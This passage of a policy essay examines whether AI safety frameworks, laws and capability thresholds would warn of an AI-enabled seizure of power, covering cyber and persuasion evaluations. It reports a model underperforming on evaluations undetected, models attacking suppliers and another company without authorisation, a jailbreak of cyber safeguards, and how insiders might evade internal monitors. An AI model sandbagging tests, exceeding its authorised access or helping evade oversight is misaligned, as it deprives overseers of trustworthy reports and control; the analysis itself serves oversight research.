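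Karnofsky himself didn't apply the condition so literally. He included automated AI research among his six tripwires partly because a company or country a few months ahead could gain vastly more capable models and upset the balance of power. He also suggested that the best response to a highly persuasive model might sometimes be to let everyone use it, since a ban would favour people willing to break it. So the condition is easy to fix. Evaluators could compare the danger if everyone had the model with the danger if only one actor did.

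Karnofsky also wants a tripwire only where the safeguards may be difficult or costly, because a company can adopt easy and inexpensive ones as soon as a risk seems at all likely. Power concentration needs both kinds of safeguard. Reliable audits for secret loyalties may require new research, and a country may need years to settle whom its military AI must obey. But telling legislators what an internal model can do is fairly easy, so by Karnofsky's reasoning a company should do it now rather than wait for a tripwire to be crossed.

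The potential damage must also be very high. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. In principle, he says, safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications of AI. By this test, a safeguard that costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of a coup by one percentage point is worth having if a coup would do more than $100 billion of damage. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so a coup that cut output by a third of 1 percent for a single year would do about that much. But if damage is measured only by lost output, a coup that permanently ended free elections would count as zero damage as long as output stayed the same.

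One could try to put a price on self-government by asking people what they would pay to keep it, but there is no agreed figure comparable to the cost of a pandemic or a cyberattack. Karnofsky also found it difficult to quantify the damage from a manipulated election, but he included persuasion anyway because the harm seemed at least plausibly large enough. Power concentration would meet the same standard.

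He adds that the damage must stay high even after people respond to the new capability. Fraud may fail this test, because banks that suffered early attacks would improve their defences, perhaps with the same AI. Courts and opposition parties might adapt to a power grab in a similar way, but only if they saw it coming and had good enough AI themselves, and exclusive access makes both less likely.

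The next condition is that a tripwire's description should help people design a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For biology, that could mean having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Nobody can stage a real coup as an experiment, but researchers could run a war game in which one team tries to take over a fictional government and another tries to stop it, and vary which team has the better model. That would at least measure the effect of a capability gap. However, researchers have no successful AI-enabled coup to compare the war game with, whereas they could check a laboratory exercise against what experts can actually do.

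Finally, the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon. Karnofsky mostly considered skills that some humans already have and that a remote worker could use through a computer. He then asked what would happen if many users could run copies of a worker with those skills. Legal advice and hacking fit this description, but a robot army doesn't. No single human expert can do the work of a whole civil service, though many copies of an AI worker might. The digital parts of a power grab could therefore meet this test well before the physical ones.

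Karnofsky left some capabilities off his list because another tripwire would give early warning of them. This may be the best argument against a separate threshold for power concentration, since automated AI research could serve as the warning. But the argument works only if the warning leads to the right protections. His suggestions for the automated AI research tripwire include regulatory oversight, international coordination and strong protection of the weights. These would help against a reckless race or a foreign thief, but would do less about a chief executive who already has access.

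### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Legislators have had to define the harms that developers must guard against. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with this law and European rules, has nearly the same test of "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses".

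These figures are far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's own definition, but a bloodless seizure of power would still usually fall outside them. Confiscated property might count as a loss, but SB 53 also requires that the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Even a violent coup might not qualify, because the danger can come from the person who controls the AI. If a president personally orders an AI-controlled army to fire on protesters, a human is overseeing the AI and it has not escaped control.

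New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also defines the harm in terms of deaths, injuries and financial damage, so a takeover that caused none of these would not count under it.

European law is broader. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", with no minimum number of deaths or dollars. The end of free elections would surely qualify, although the Act covers it only if the risk comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities". The EU Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also tells developers to look for others and gives concentration of power as an example. So a bloodless seizure of power could count as a systemic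 risk in Europe, but the developer would first have to identify it as one for its own model.

### What the frameworks track

OpenAI names the same four risks in its Frontier Governance Framework. It places influence operations, election interference and other efforts to undermine democratic processes under harmful manipulation. This category covers part of one route to concentrated power, but OpenAI has not yet worked out risk tiers for it and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Such monitoring would catch a customer's propaganda campaign more easily than an executive's use of an unreleased model. The framework applies to some internal models, but only for risks from circumventing oversight mechanisms.

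| Framework | Risks it covers | Closest it comes to power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | One actor hacking military systems |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Election interference and damage to democratic processes |
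| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains | Disruption of the global balance of power; misuse by company insiders |

Anthropic comes closest to tracking power concentration. Its threshold for automated research covers fields such as weapons, robotics and AI itself, where rapid progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic currently tests only for automated AI research. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems" and is not tied to any particular statute. A bloodless seizure of power could meet that definition, at least if it affected more than one country. A president who took over a small state might not change the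 global balance of power much.

At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use its models to do significantly more catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". These safeguards address exclusive access far more directly than an ordinary rule against misuse does.

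However, Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its own, more modest plan is to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that departs from the public constitution describing how its models should behave. Such a search might expose an attempt to build a secret loyalty into a model, as long as the person responsible didn't also control the search.

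Anthropic has also made a promise that depends partly on a capability gap. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay its work as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise is meant to use that lead to gain time for safety, but it would also apply when exclusive access to such a model was most dangerous.

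Google DeepMind (2025) bases its framework on Critical Capability Levels, including one for harmful manipulation. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. METR's December 2025 comparison, which predates that change, did not include power concentration in its table of threats for any company.

OpenAI's list may change as well. When OpenAI (2026) published its legal framework in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. OpenAI still applied the thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the critical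 level for cyber capability. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page include new rules for how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on shared capability thresholds and prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI also said the rules should not give one company a monopoly. The proposal therefore acknowledges that safety rules can concentrate power, but treats concentration as something to avoid when writing the rules rather than as a risk with its own threshold.

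### Reporting a risk that has no threshold

Anthropic's periodic risk reports avoid much of this difficulty. A threshold needs a defined capability, a test and a level, but a company can use a report to discuss a danger it doesn't yet know how to measure.

Anthropic must explain in each report how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess, and it must cover "at a minimum" the threats on its own list. It must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether the benefits justify that risk, and include anything else material to the analysis. If Anthropic chose to assess power concentration, it could describe who can use its best internal model, how far that model is ahead of public ones, and what would stop an executive from misusing it. Those facts greatly affect the danger, and a capability score would not include them.

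A report can be useful even if a model hasn't crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so outsiders could examine the evidence without Anthropic first having to declare the threshold crossed. A company may also be more candid about a risk if admitting it doesn't automatically force the company to stop work.

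The weakness is that a report doesn't oblige Anthropic to act. Anthropic also doesn't have to assess power concentration. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy give final approval to each report, and the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, usually receive it only afterward.

Outside review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. So even here, whether outsiders must check the company's work depends partly on a capability threshold.

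Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the full text, and Anthropic promises that non-disparagement agreements won't prevent staff from raising safety concerns in public. A chief executive who wanted to misuse the company's models would find it easier to leave the subject out than to risk lying to that many people in writing.

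## Offensive cyber capability as a sign that state or infrastructure control could be seized

Of the dangerous skills that AI companies track, hacking is probably the easiest to test on realistic targets. Forethought also counts it among the skills most useful for a coup. The cyber threshold should therefore be the most likely of the existing thresholds to show when a small group could seize control of a state, or of the power and water systems a state depends on. In September 2026 a model reached the top of OpenAI's cyber scale for the first time, so the threshold's value as a warning can now be judged against a real case.

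### The wording of the thresholds

Companies describe the worrying level of hacking skill quite differently. The table paraphrases their thresholds from the texts that Anterola and colleagues collected. It also includes the two cyber tripwires that Karnofsky proposed in 2024.

| Source | What the model must be able to do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing limits on large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Capability |
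| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm | Outcome |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks (exact level left open) | Never settled |
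| Karnofsky, cyber operations | Raise a moderately resourced state's remote hacking to the level of the top intelligence services | Capability |
| Karnofsky, new flaws | Dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new flaws or ways to exploit them | Capability |

Anthropic removed its cyber category in February 2026 without deciding where the threshold should be. It still tests its models for hacking ability, but no test result would require it to add safeguards.

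A capability-based threshold depends only on what a model can do, while an outcome-based threshold depends on how much extra harm is likely to follow. Suppose a model can automate attacks on well-protected networks, but banks, hospitals and utilities have already used it to find and repair their flaws. The model would reach OpenAI's High level but might not reach Google DeepMind's threshold, because little extra harm would result.

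An outcome-based threshold looks better suited to power concentration, because the likely harm depends partly on how well other people can defend themselves. But Google DeepMind compares an attacker who has the model with one who has no generative AI. For a coup, it is more useful to compare the attacker's AI with the AI that the army or the electricity company has. Outcomes are also much harder to check than capabilities, because testers can count a model's successes against a practice network but not the attacks it will cause next year.

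OpenAI's wording describes a model that works "without human intervention," which matters a great deal for a coup, though OpenAI may not have intended the connection. A plotter who needs fifty hackers has to trust fifty people, any of whom might refuse or talk, and such a model removes that problem. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. It calls the High level vague and says the Critical level sounds extremely high. Five loyal specialists with a very good AI assistant might be enough for a coup, and a threshold that depends on automation could miss that risk.

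Karnofsky doubted whether his cyber tripwires met his own standard for damage. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost an estimated $10 billion, and he thought annual losses could reach tens of billions if attacks like it became common. He found the damage from state hacking harder to estimate. When hackers stole records from the US government's personnel office, arguably the most important effect was the harm to American spying in China, which is hard to value in dollars. He concluded that the case for very high damage was probably weaker for cyber than for some of his other tripwires.

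Karnofsky's tripwire for state programmes also shows how a gain in cyber skill can spread power. If a middling state catches up with the best intelligence services, more countries have that ability. This may make war more likely, but it doesn't concentrate power. A similar gain would concentrate power if it went to a faction inside one country, or if a leading service used the same model to pull further ahead. Karnofsky comes closer to describing this danger when he warns that a state with a stolen model could privately exploit a large supply of new software flaws.

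### From a break-in to control of a state

Forethought describes several ways hacking could help someone take power, the most direct being to break into an army's autonomous weapons. A group with a large lead in cyber skill might enter many systems at once, disable some and use the others. It wouldn't need to control all of them. Of the more than 200 successful coups Forethought counts between 1950 and 2010, some needed only a few battalions because the plotters stopped the rest of the army from intervening.

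Whether offensive cyber capability could let someone seize control of a state or its infrastructure depends first on how automated the army is. Armies are already vulnerable to hacking, but Forethought judged in 2025 that their autonomous systems were neither capable nor common enough for hacking to produce a coup. Hacking a tank's computer does not give a plotter command of its crew. If the army replaced the crew with AI, the same hack could be far more useful, even though the hacking model's score on a cyber test would not change.

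The attacker also needs the weapons to run on similar software. If ten kinds of drone run on ten unrelated systems, an attacker has to compromise each system separately. Forethought fears that many weapons will share the same flaws because one leading AI project will have designed most of them, possibly in a hurry and with a lot of reused software. An army's purchasing records would be better evidence of how much its weapons have in common than any evaluation of the attacker's model.

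A plotter who hacks an army's machines must then keep control of them. A cyber test ends when the model reaches its goal, but a real army's technicians would try to shut down the captured machines, cut their connections or restore the original software. Forethought describes a scenario in which a president hacks the army's robots, but doesn't explain why technicians could not recover them a week later. The president might have arrested the technicians by then, or his cyber tools might defeat every attempt, but either way the outcome depends on what happens after the break-in.

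Hacking could also help with a coup by human soldiers. Coups often succeed by appearing inevitable, since people are reluctant to resist a side that seems to have won. Forethought suggests that someone with exclusive access to powerful cyber tools could create that impression by breaking into military communications. This wouldn't require robots, but officers would have to believe the messages and act on them, and some might call a colleague to check, or refuse. Testing whether a model can get into a network doesn't measure whether officers would obey messages sent through it.

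In another of Forethought's scenarios, an army relies heavily on AI for strategic advice. Several companies supply advisers, but most personnel use the same one because it is the best. A few officers with clearance for the most advanced cyber tools compromise this adviser and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. The plan works only if nearly everyone uses the same adviser and trusts it. If half the officers used a different one, they would get conflicting advice, which would suggest that something was wrong.

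Attacks on infrastructure are less directly connected to political control. A group that cuts off a city's electricity does not govern the city, and engineers will try to restore the supply. The group might extort concessions if it could repeat the attack at will. Forethought describes a different use, in which a head of state secretly attacks his own country's infrastructure, blames another country and invokes emergency powers. His authority would then come from the emergency law, so the plan could fail if judges and legislators didn't believe him.

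The arithmetic of these chains makes the unmeasured conditions very important. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of a successful cyberattack by multiplying the chances of its phases, each on the assumption that the earlier phases have succeeded. The same method can continue past the break-in:

chance of seizing control = chance of breaking in × chance that the other conditions then hold

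Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of breaking in, and there is a 1 percent chance that the other conditions for seizing control hold, such as the army being automated enough and its software uniform enough. The chance of seizing control is then 0.3 percent. A much better model with a 90 percent chance of breaking in would raise it to 0.9 percent. But if the army automated heavily and bought everything from one supplier, the other conditions might have a 20 percent chance of holding, and the chance of seizing control would be 6 percent even with the original model. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the danger could grow twentyfold without any change in what a cyber test measures.

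### What the tests have found

The best public evidence on the break-in itself comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. A full attack on its simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of a separate set of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

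A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much by chance over ten attempts each. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. This simulation includes industrial control technology, so it is somewhat closer to an attack on infrastructure.

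These networks were easier targets than a defence ministry would be, because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. The model also began with access to the network, which an outside attacker would first have to gain. That assumption may be fairly realistic for a coup, because a general, a minister or the head of a company that supplies the army may already have an account on the relevant network, or know someone who does.

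The institute has also estimated how quickly models' hacking skill is growing. It measures the length of self-contained hacking tasks, in human working time, that each model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even this faster trend.

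The AI Security Institute gives good reasons to treat the exact doubling time with caution. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. It also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable, which understates what the models can do. But leaving any single model out of the February calculation still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so progress is clearly fast.

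If the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every eight months, someone six months behind the leader can handle tasks about 60 percent as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, that figure falls to about 40 percent. But the lag may be shrinking. In its 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute found that models with downloadable weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and in July 2026 it reported a narrower gap. It warned that this did not show whether such models would soon match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

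### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, and by 1 September it had concluded that the model met the Critical level.

Part of the evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Directed by human experts, Astra also found new flaws in both a well-protected web browser and a well-protected operating system, and built working attacks from them.

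This is stronger evidence than a test on a simulated network, because the software is real and its makers have tried hard to secure it. However, OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while its published examples involve browsers and an operating system. It did not report a test on a weapon or a power grid. A new flaw in a popular browser would be extremely valuable to criminals and spies, but its value for a coup depends on what software the army uses.

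Irregular, an outside company, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests, done in cooperation with OpenAI, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38 percent), compared with 34 (15 percent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed most of the challenges. Someone plotting to seize control might need only one success against the right target, or might need many at once.

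The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company had promised in 2025 to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models, prompted by the Astra results and an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools, and estimates that monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI released the model broadly on 3 September, four weeks after the first announcement, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber functions (*Safety overview*, 2026).

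OpenAI designed its safeguards to protect against malicious users and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. Forethought most fears a somewhat different danger, an executive or official with legitimate access. The refusals and account checks that stop a criminal customer would do little against an executive who could order staff to remove them.

Internal monitoring might do more. OpenAI says its monitors look for unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards, and alert its safety, security and research teams in the most serious cases. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. An executive who used Astra to break into military systems could therefore set off an alert. But the people who receive it work for the company he runs, and he might be able to tell them the work was an authorised test.

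### Warnings without a power grab

A model can reach a cyber threshold without making a coup any more likely, most clearly when the people who defend important systems have the same model and use it first. Karnofsky thought such a model might be at least as useful for defence as for attack, though he wasn't confident of this in the short run. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix and get every user to install it, while an attacker can use the flaw immediately.

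A model's score on a cyber test reveals little about who can use its skill. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from the spring of 2026, are an example. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did, but it was available to anyone through ChatGPT, while Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out. The terms of release don't fully determine who can use the skill either. The institute found a way past all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, although OpenAI later updated them.

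Wide access protects a country only if the defenders are independent of the attacker. In Forethought's hacking scenario, the attacker is the president, who also commands the people responsible for securing the army's robots. He could order them not to fix a flaw, or replace an official who insisted on fixing it. Giving the army a better model would not help much unless someone outside his control could check the results.

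Many warnings will also concern dangers other than a seizure of power. At the High level, OpenAI is mainly worried about more attacks of the kinds that already happen, and most of those attackers want money or secrets. A model can also attack systems without orders from anyone. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Astra, in simulations, made unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks are a serious safety problem, but no person gains power from them. They might even discourage someone plotting to seize control, who would need a model that did only what they wanted.

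False warnings waste effort, and if every new leading model reaches the threshold, people who worry about coups will soon learn to ignore it. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and reached Critical in September. As far as anyone knows, none of the companies or officials with access to these models has attempted a coup.

### Power grabs without a warning

The greater danger is that a threshold for cyber capability would miss a coup that doesn't depend on hacking. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and only one relies mainly on hacking. The other three, which use openly loyal systems, secretly loyal ones or a new force built in secret, don't require any.

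Power can also change hands without hacking. A government may have broad legal powers that it rarely uses because it has too few officials. With cheap AI labour, it could investigate every opponent for minor offences and leave its supporters alone. A company that became rich enough to bypass the state would not need to hack anything either. In these cases, a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at law or business could be more useful than Astra.

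Hacking might still help someone seize control even if no model reaches the threshold. A plotter inside the army may know which system everyone relies on, who has the passwords and when the technicians are away, so he might need only modest technical help. OpenAI's thresholds describe skill against well-protected targets, but a target is much less protected against someone who already works there.

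The developer might also hide the skill by telling the model to underperform on outsiders' tests. In 2025 this was largely a theoretical concern, but OpenAI has since found that Astra could underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing when the company pushed it to evade them. OpenAI did this as an experiment and published the result, and it says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A dishonest executive could give similar instructions and publish only the low scores. A cyber threshold therefore works best when the tester controls the evaluation and can get the model to do its best, which is least likely when the developer is the threat.

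### Why cyber may still be the best early warning

Despite these failures, there is a good case for watching cyber skill more closely than any other single capability. Testers can track it by giving successive models the same network and comparing the results, which they can't do for a coup. Hacking also offers a more direct route to coercive force than most skills do. Weapons, military communications and power stations increasingly run on software, so someone who controls the software may be able to use force, or prevent others from using it, without first persuading thousands of people.

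Cyber skill may also indicate how capable a model is in general. The AI Security Institute calculated from METR's data that the length of ordinary software tasks AI can complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for hacking tasks. If other skills improve at a similar pace, a jump in hacking ability could signal that better strategic advice and automated research, which are harder to test, are coming. But if a cyber score mostly reflects general ability, it is weak evidence of whether anyone is in a position to take over a state.

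The argument from measurement is weaker than it was a year ago, because models are nearing the top of the tests' range. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest hacking tasks every time, even with the limit on tokens. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so a model twice as capable as Astra would get the same label, even if one person had exclusive access to it. The institute is building networks with active defenders, which should help. Karnofsky suggested a harder test, in which hackers of the kind that mid-level states employ would use the model to attempt, with permission, attacks as difficult as those the best intelligence services have managed. If a defence ministry volunteered its own systems for such a test, the result would provide evidence about the defenders as well as the model.

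Offensive cyber capability gives an attacker something close to coercive force only where machines have replaced people. On Forethought's account, armies had not automated enough by 2025 for hacking to enable a coup, so OpenAI's highest warning may have come before the worst version of the danger. That timing is useful if somebody uses the time to prepare. A government can find out how many of its army's weapons run on the same software and what officers will do when they receive an order they cannot verify, but a developer can't. Since the plotter might be the government's own leader, a legislature or court would need to see the answers too. They would need to check again whenever the army replaced more soldiers with machines, even if no company had released a better model.

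## Persuasion and strategic planning as indicators

Where people still do the governing and the fighting, a would-be ruler has to win over voters, get officials to cooperate and outmanoeuvre rivals. AI could help by persuading people or planning the campaign. But politicians have always needed both skills, and most use them lawfully, so it is hard to say how much of either should count as dangerous.

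### What a changed vote costs

Karnofsky's proposed tripwire for persuasion is a model that dramatically increases the effect of professional persuasion per dollar, for instance by holding conversations that change more votes than the same money spent on advertising. To test a model, specialists in political persuasion would use it to build the best campaign they could. Researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to that campaign or a traditional one and compare how each group planned to vote. Political scientists' existing studies of how well television advertising and canvassing work would provide a benchmark.

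The calculation is simple:

cost per changed vote = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of people reached who change their vote

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) provides figures for comparing the cost of changing a vote through video advertising and through a chatbot. Campaign professionals told the researchers that video advertising in the 2024 election cycle cost about $50 per thousand viewings. If one viewing in 2,000 changes a vote, each changed vote costs $100. The researchers recruited people to talk to the chatbot through advertisements on Meta. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents to run the model. If 5 in every 100 conversations change a vote, roughly the effect in the paper's survey experiments, each changed vote costs about $74.

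| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Share who change their vote | Cost per changed vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertising, campaign professionals' price | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Video advertising, price from Google's data | $0.003 to $0.008 | 0.05% | $5 to $16 |
| Chatbot, full conversation | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, shorter conversation | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot that the voter already uses (hypothetical) | $0.05 | 5% | $1 |

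The comparison depends heavily on the price of advertising. At the professionals' price for advertising, the chatbot is somewhat cheaper ($74 compared with $100), but advertising is much cheaper at the far lower price that Google's data imply for YouTube.

Almost all of the chatbot's cost comes from getting people to talk to it. Doubling the model's persuasiveness would cut the cost per vote to $37, while making it free to run would save only a dollar. A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have to recruit them, which is why the hypothetical cost in the last row is so low. That figure is surely too optimistic, since someone who asks for a recipe hasn't agreed to discuss an election and might resent it. Still, the largest saving in the table comes from already having an audience, and a test of the model's persuasiveness would produce the same score whether the company or an ordinary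 customer was using it.

### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive current models are. The researchers, most of them at Oxford University or the AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

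In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was a randomly assigned human or AI, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Compared with that group, AI persuaders moved opinion by about 14 points on average, more than any class of human persuader did.

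| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The human debaters had a fair chance. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then spent another eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance.

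In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The experiment compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence relative to a non-political chat, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half to write. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

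These results suggest that a threshold set at the level of the best human persuaders would be unhelpful as a warning of power concentration. The AI persuaders were commercial models such as ChatGPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, so models that rival parties could all use would already have crossed it. A higher threshold might be more useful, but it would need to specify how much better than a champion debater a model must be, and nobody knows what level would let one actor dominate a country's politics.

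The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes experiments in three countries in which the effects of AI conversations on voters partly lasted for more than a month. Some influence therefore persists, but a campaign that measured it on the day of the conversation would greatly overestimate how much lasts. If the effect on votes faded as much as the effect on opinions did, the $74 vote would cost about $500 several months later. The effects of advertising fade too, so a fair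 comparison would measure both on election day.

### From one conversation to a whole electorate

Someone who moves from 20 to 34 on a scale of agreement still opposes the policy, so a 14-point shift doesn't mean that 14 percent of people change their vote. Still, the AI persuaded 48 percent of initial opponents to support the policy, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. But agreeing with a policy in a survey is much easier than abandoning a party or obeying an illegal order.

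Even a very persuasive chatbot has to reach enough people to change an election. Suppose a country has 40 million voters and a campaign gets 1 percent of them to talk to its chatbot. If 5 percent of those people change their vote, the campaign gains 20,000 votes for about $1.5 million, which would decide only a very close election. To gain 800,000 votes, or 2 percent of the electorate, it would need conversations with 16 million people. Many of them would not want to discuss politics with a machine for 15 minutes, whereas the participants in the experiments were paid volunteers.

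Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that, for influence over a whole population, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. They also warn that their participants talked to strangers by text, and that a friend or a familiar politician might be more persuasive than the people they tested. On the other hand, people may talk to AI many times, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

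Each conversation in these experiments also had only one persuader. In an election, voters hear from both sides, and the effects of two equally good models might largely cancel out. To measure the effect of a capability gap, researchers would have to give one side a better model and have the same voters talk to both models. They could then repeat the conversations over several months and measure opinions at the end. This would be expensive, but it would come much closer to testing whether exclusive access to a persuasive model could change who governs.

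Someone who wants to seize power may need to persuade only ten generals or five judges, not large numbers of voters. An experiment on whether a model can persuade strangers about British policy proposals is weak evidence of whether it could win over a general who knows he could go to prison and can ask colleagues what they think.

### When sharing may be safer than a ban

Karnofsky argues for sometimes letting everyone use a highly persuasive model because a ban would restrain only those who obey it. When he wrote in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibited using their models for political persuasion. Under such rules, a party that steals the weights or tricks the model into helping gains an advantage in every election over parties that comply.

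The argument is stronger for power concentration than for ordinary misuse, because the people who run the company are best placed to ignore a ban and don't have to steal anything. If the model is public, their opponents at least have the same tool and know what it can do.

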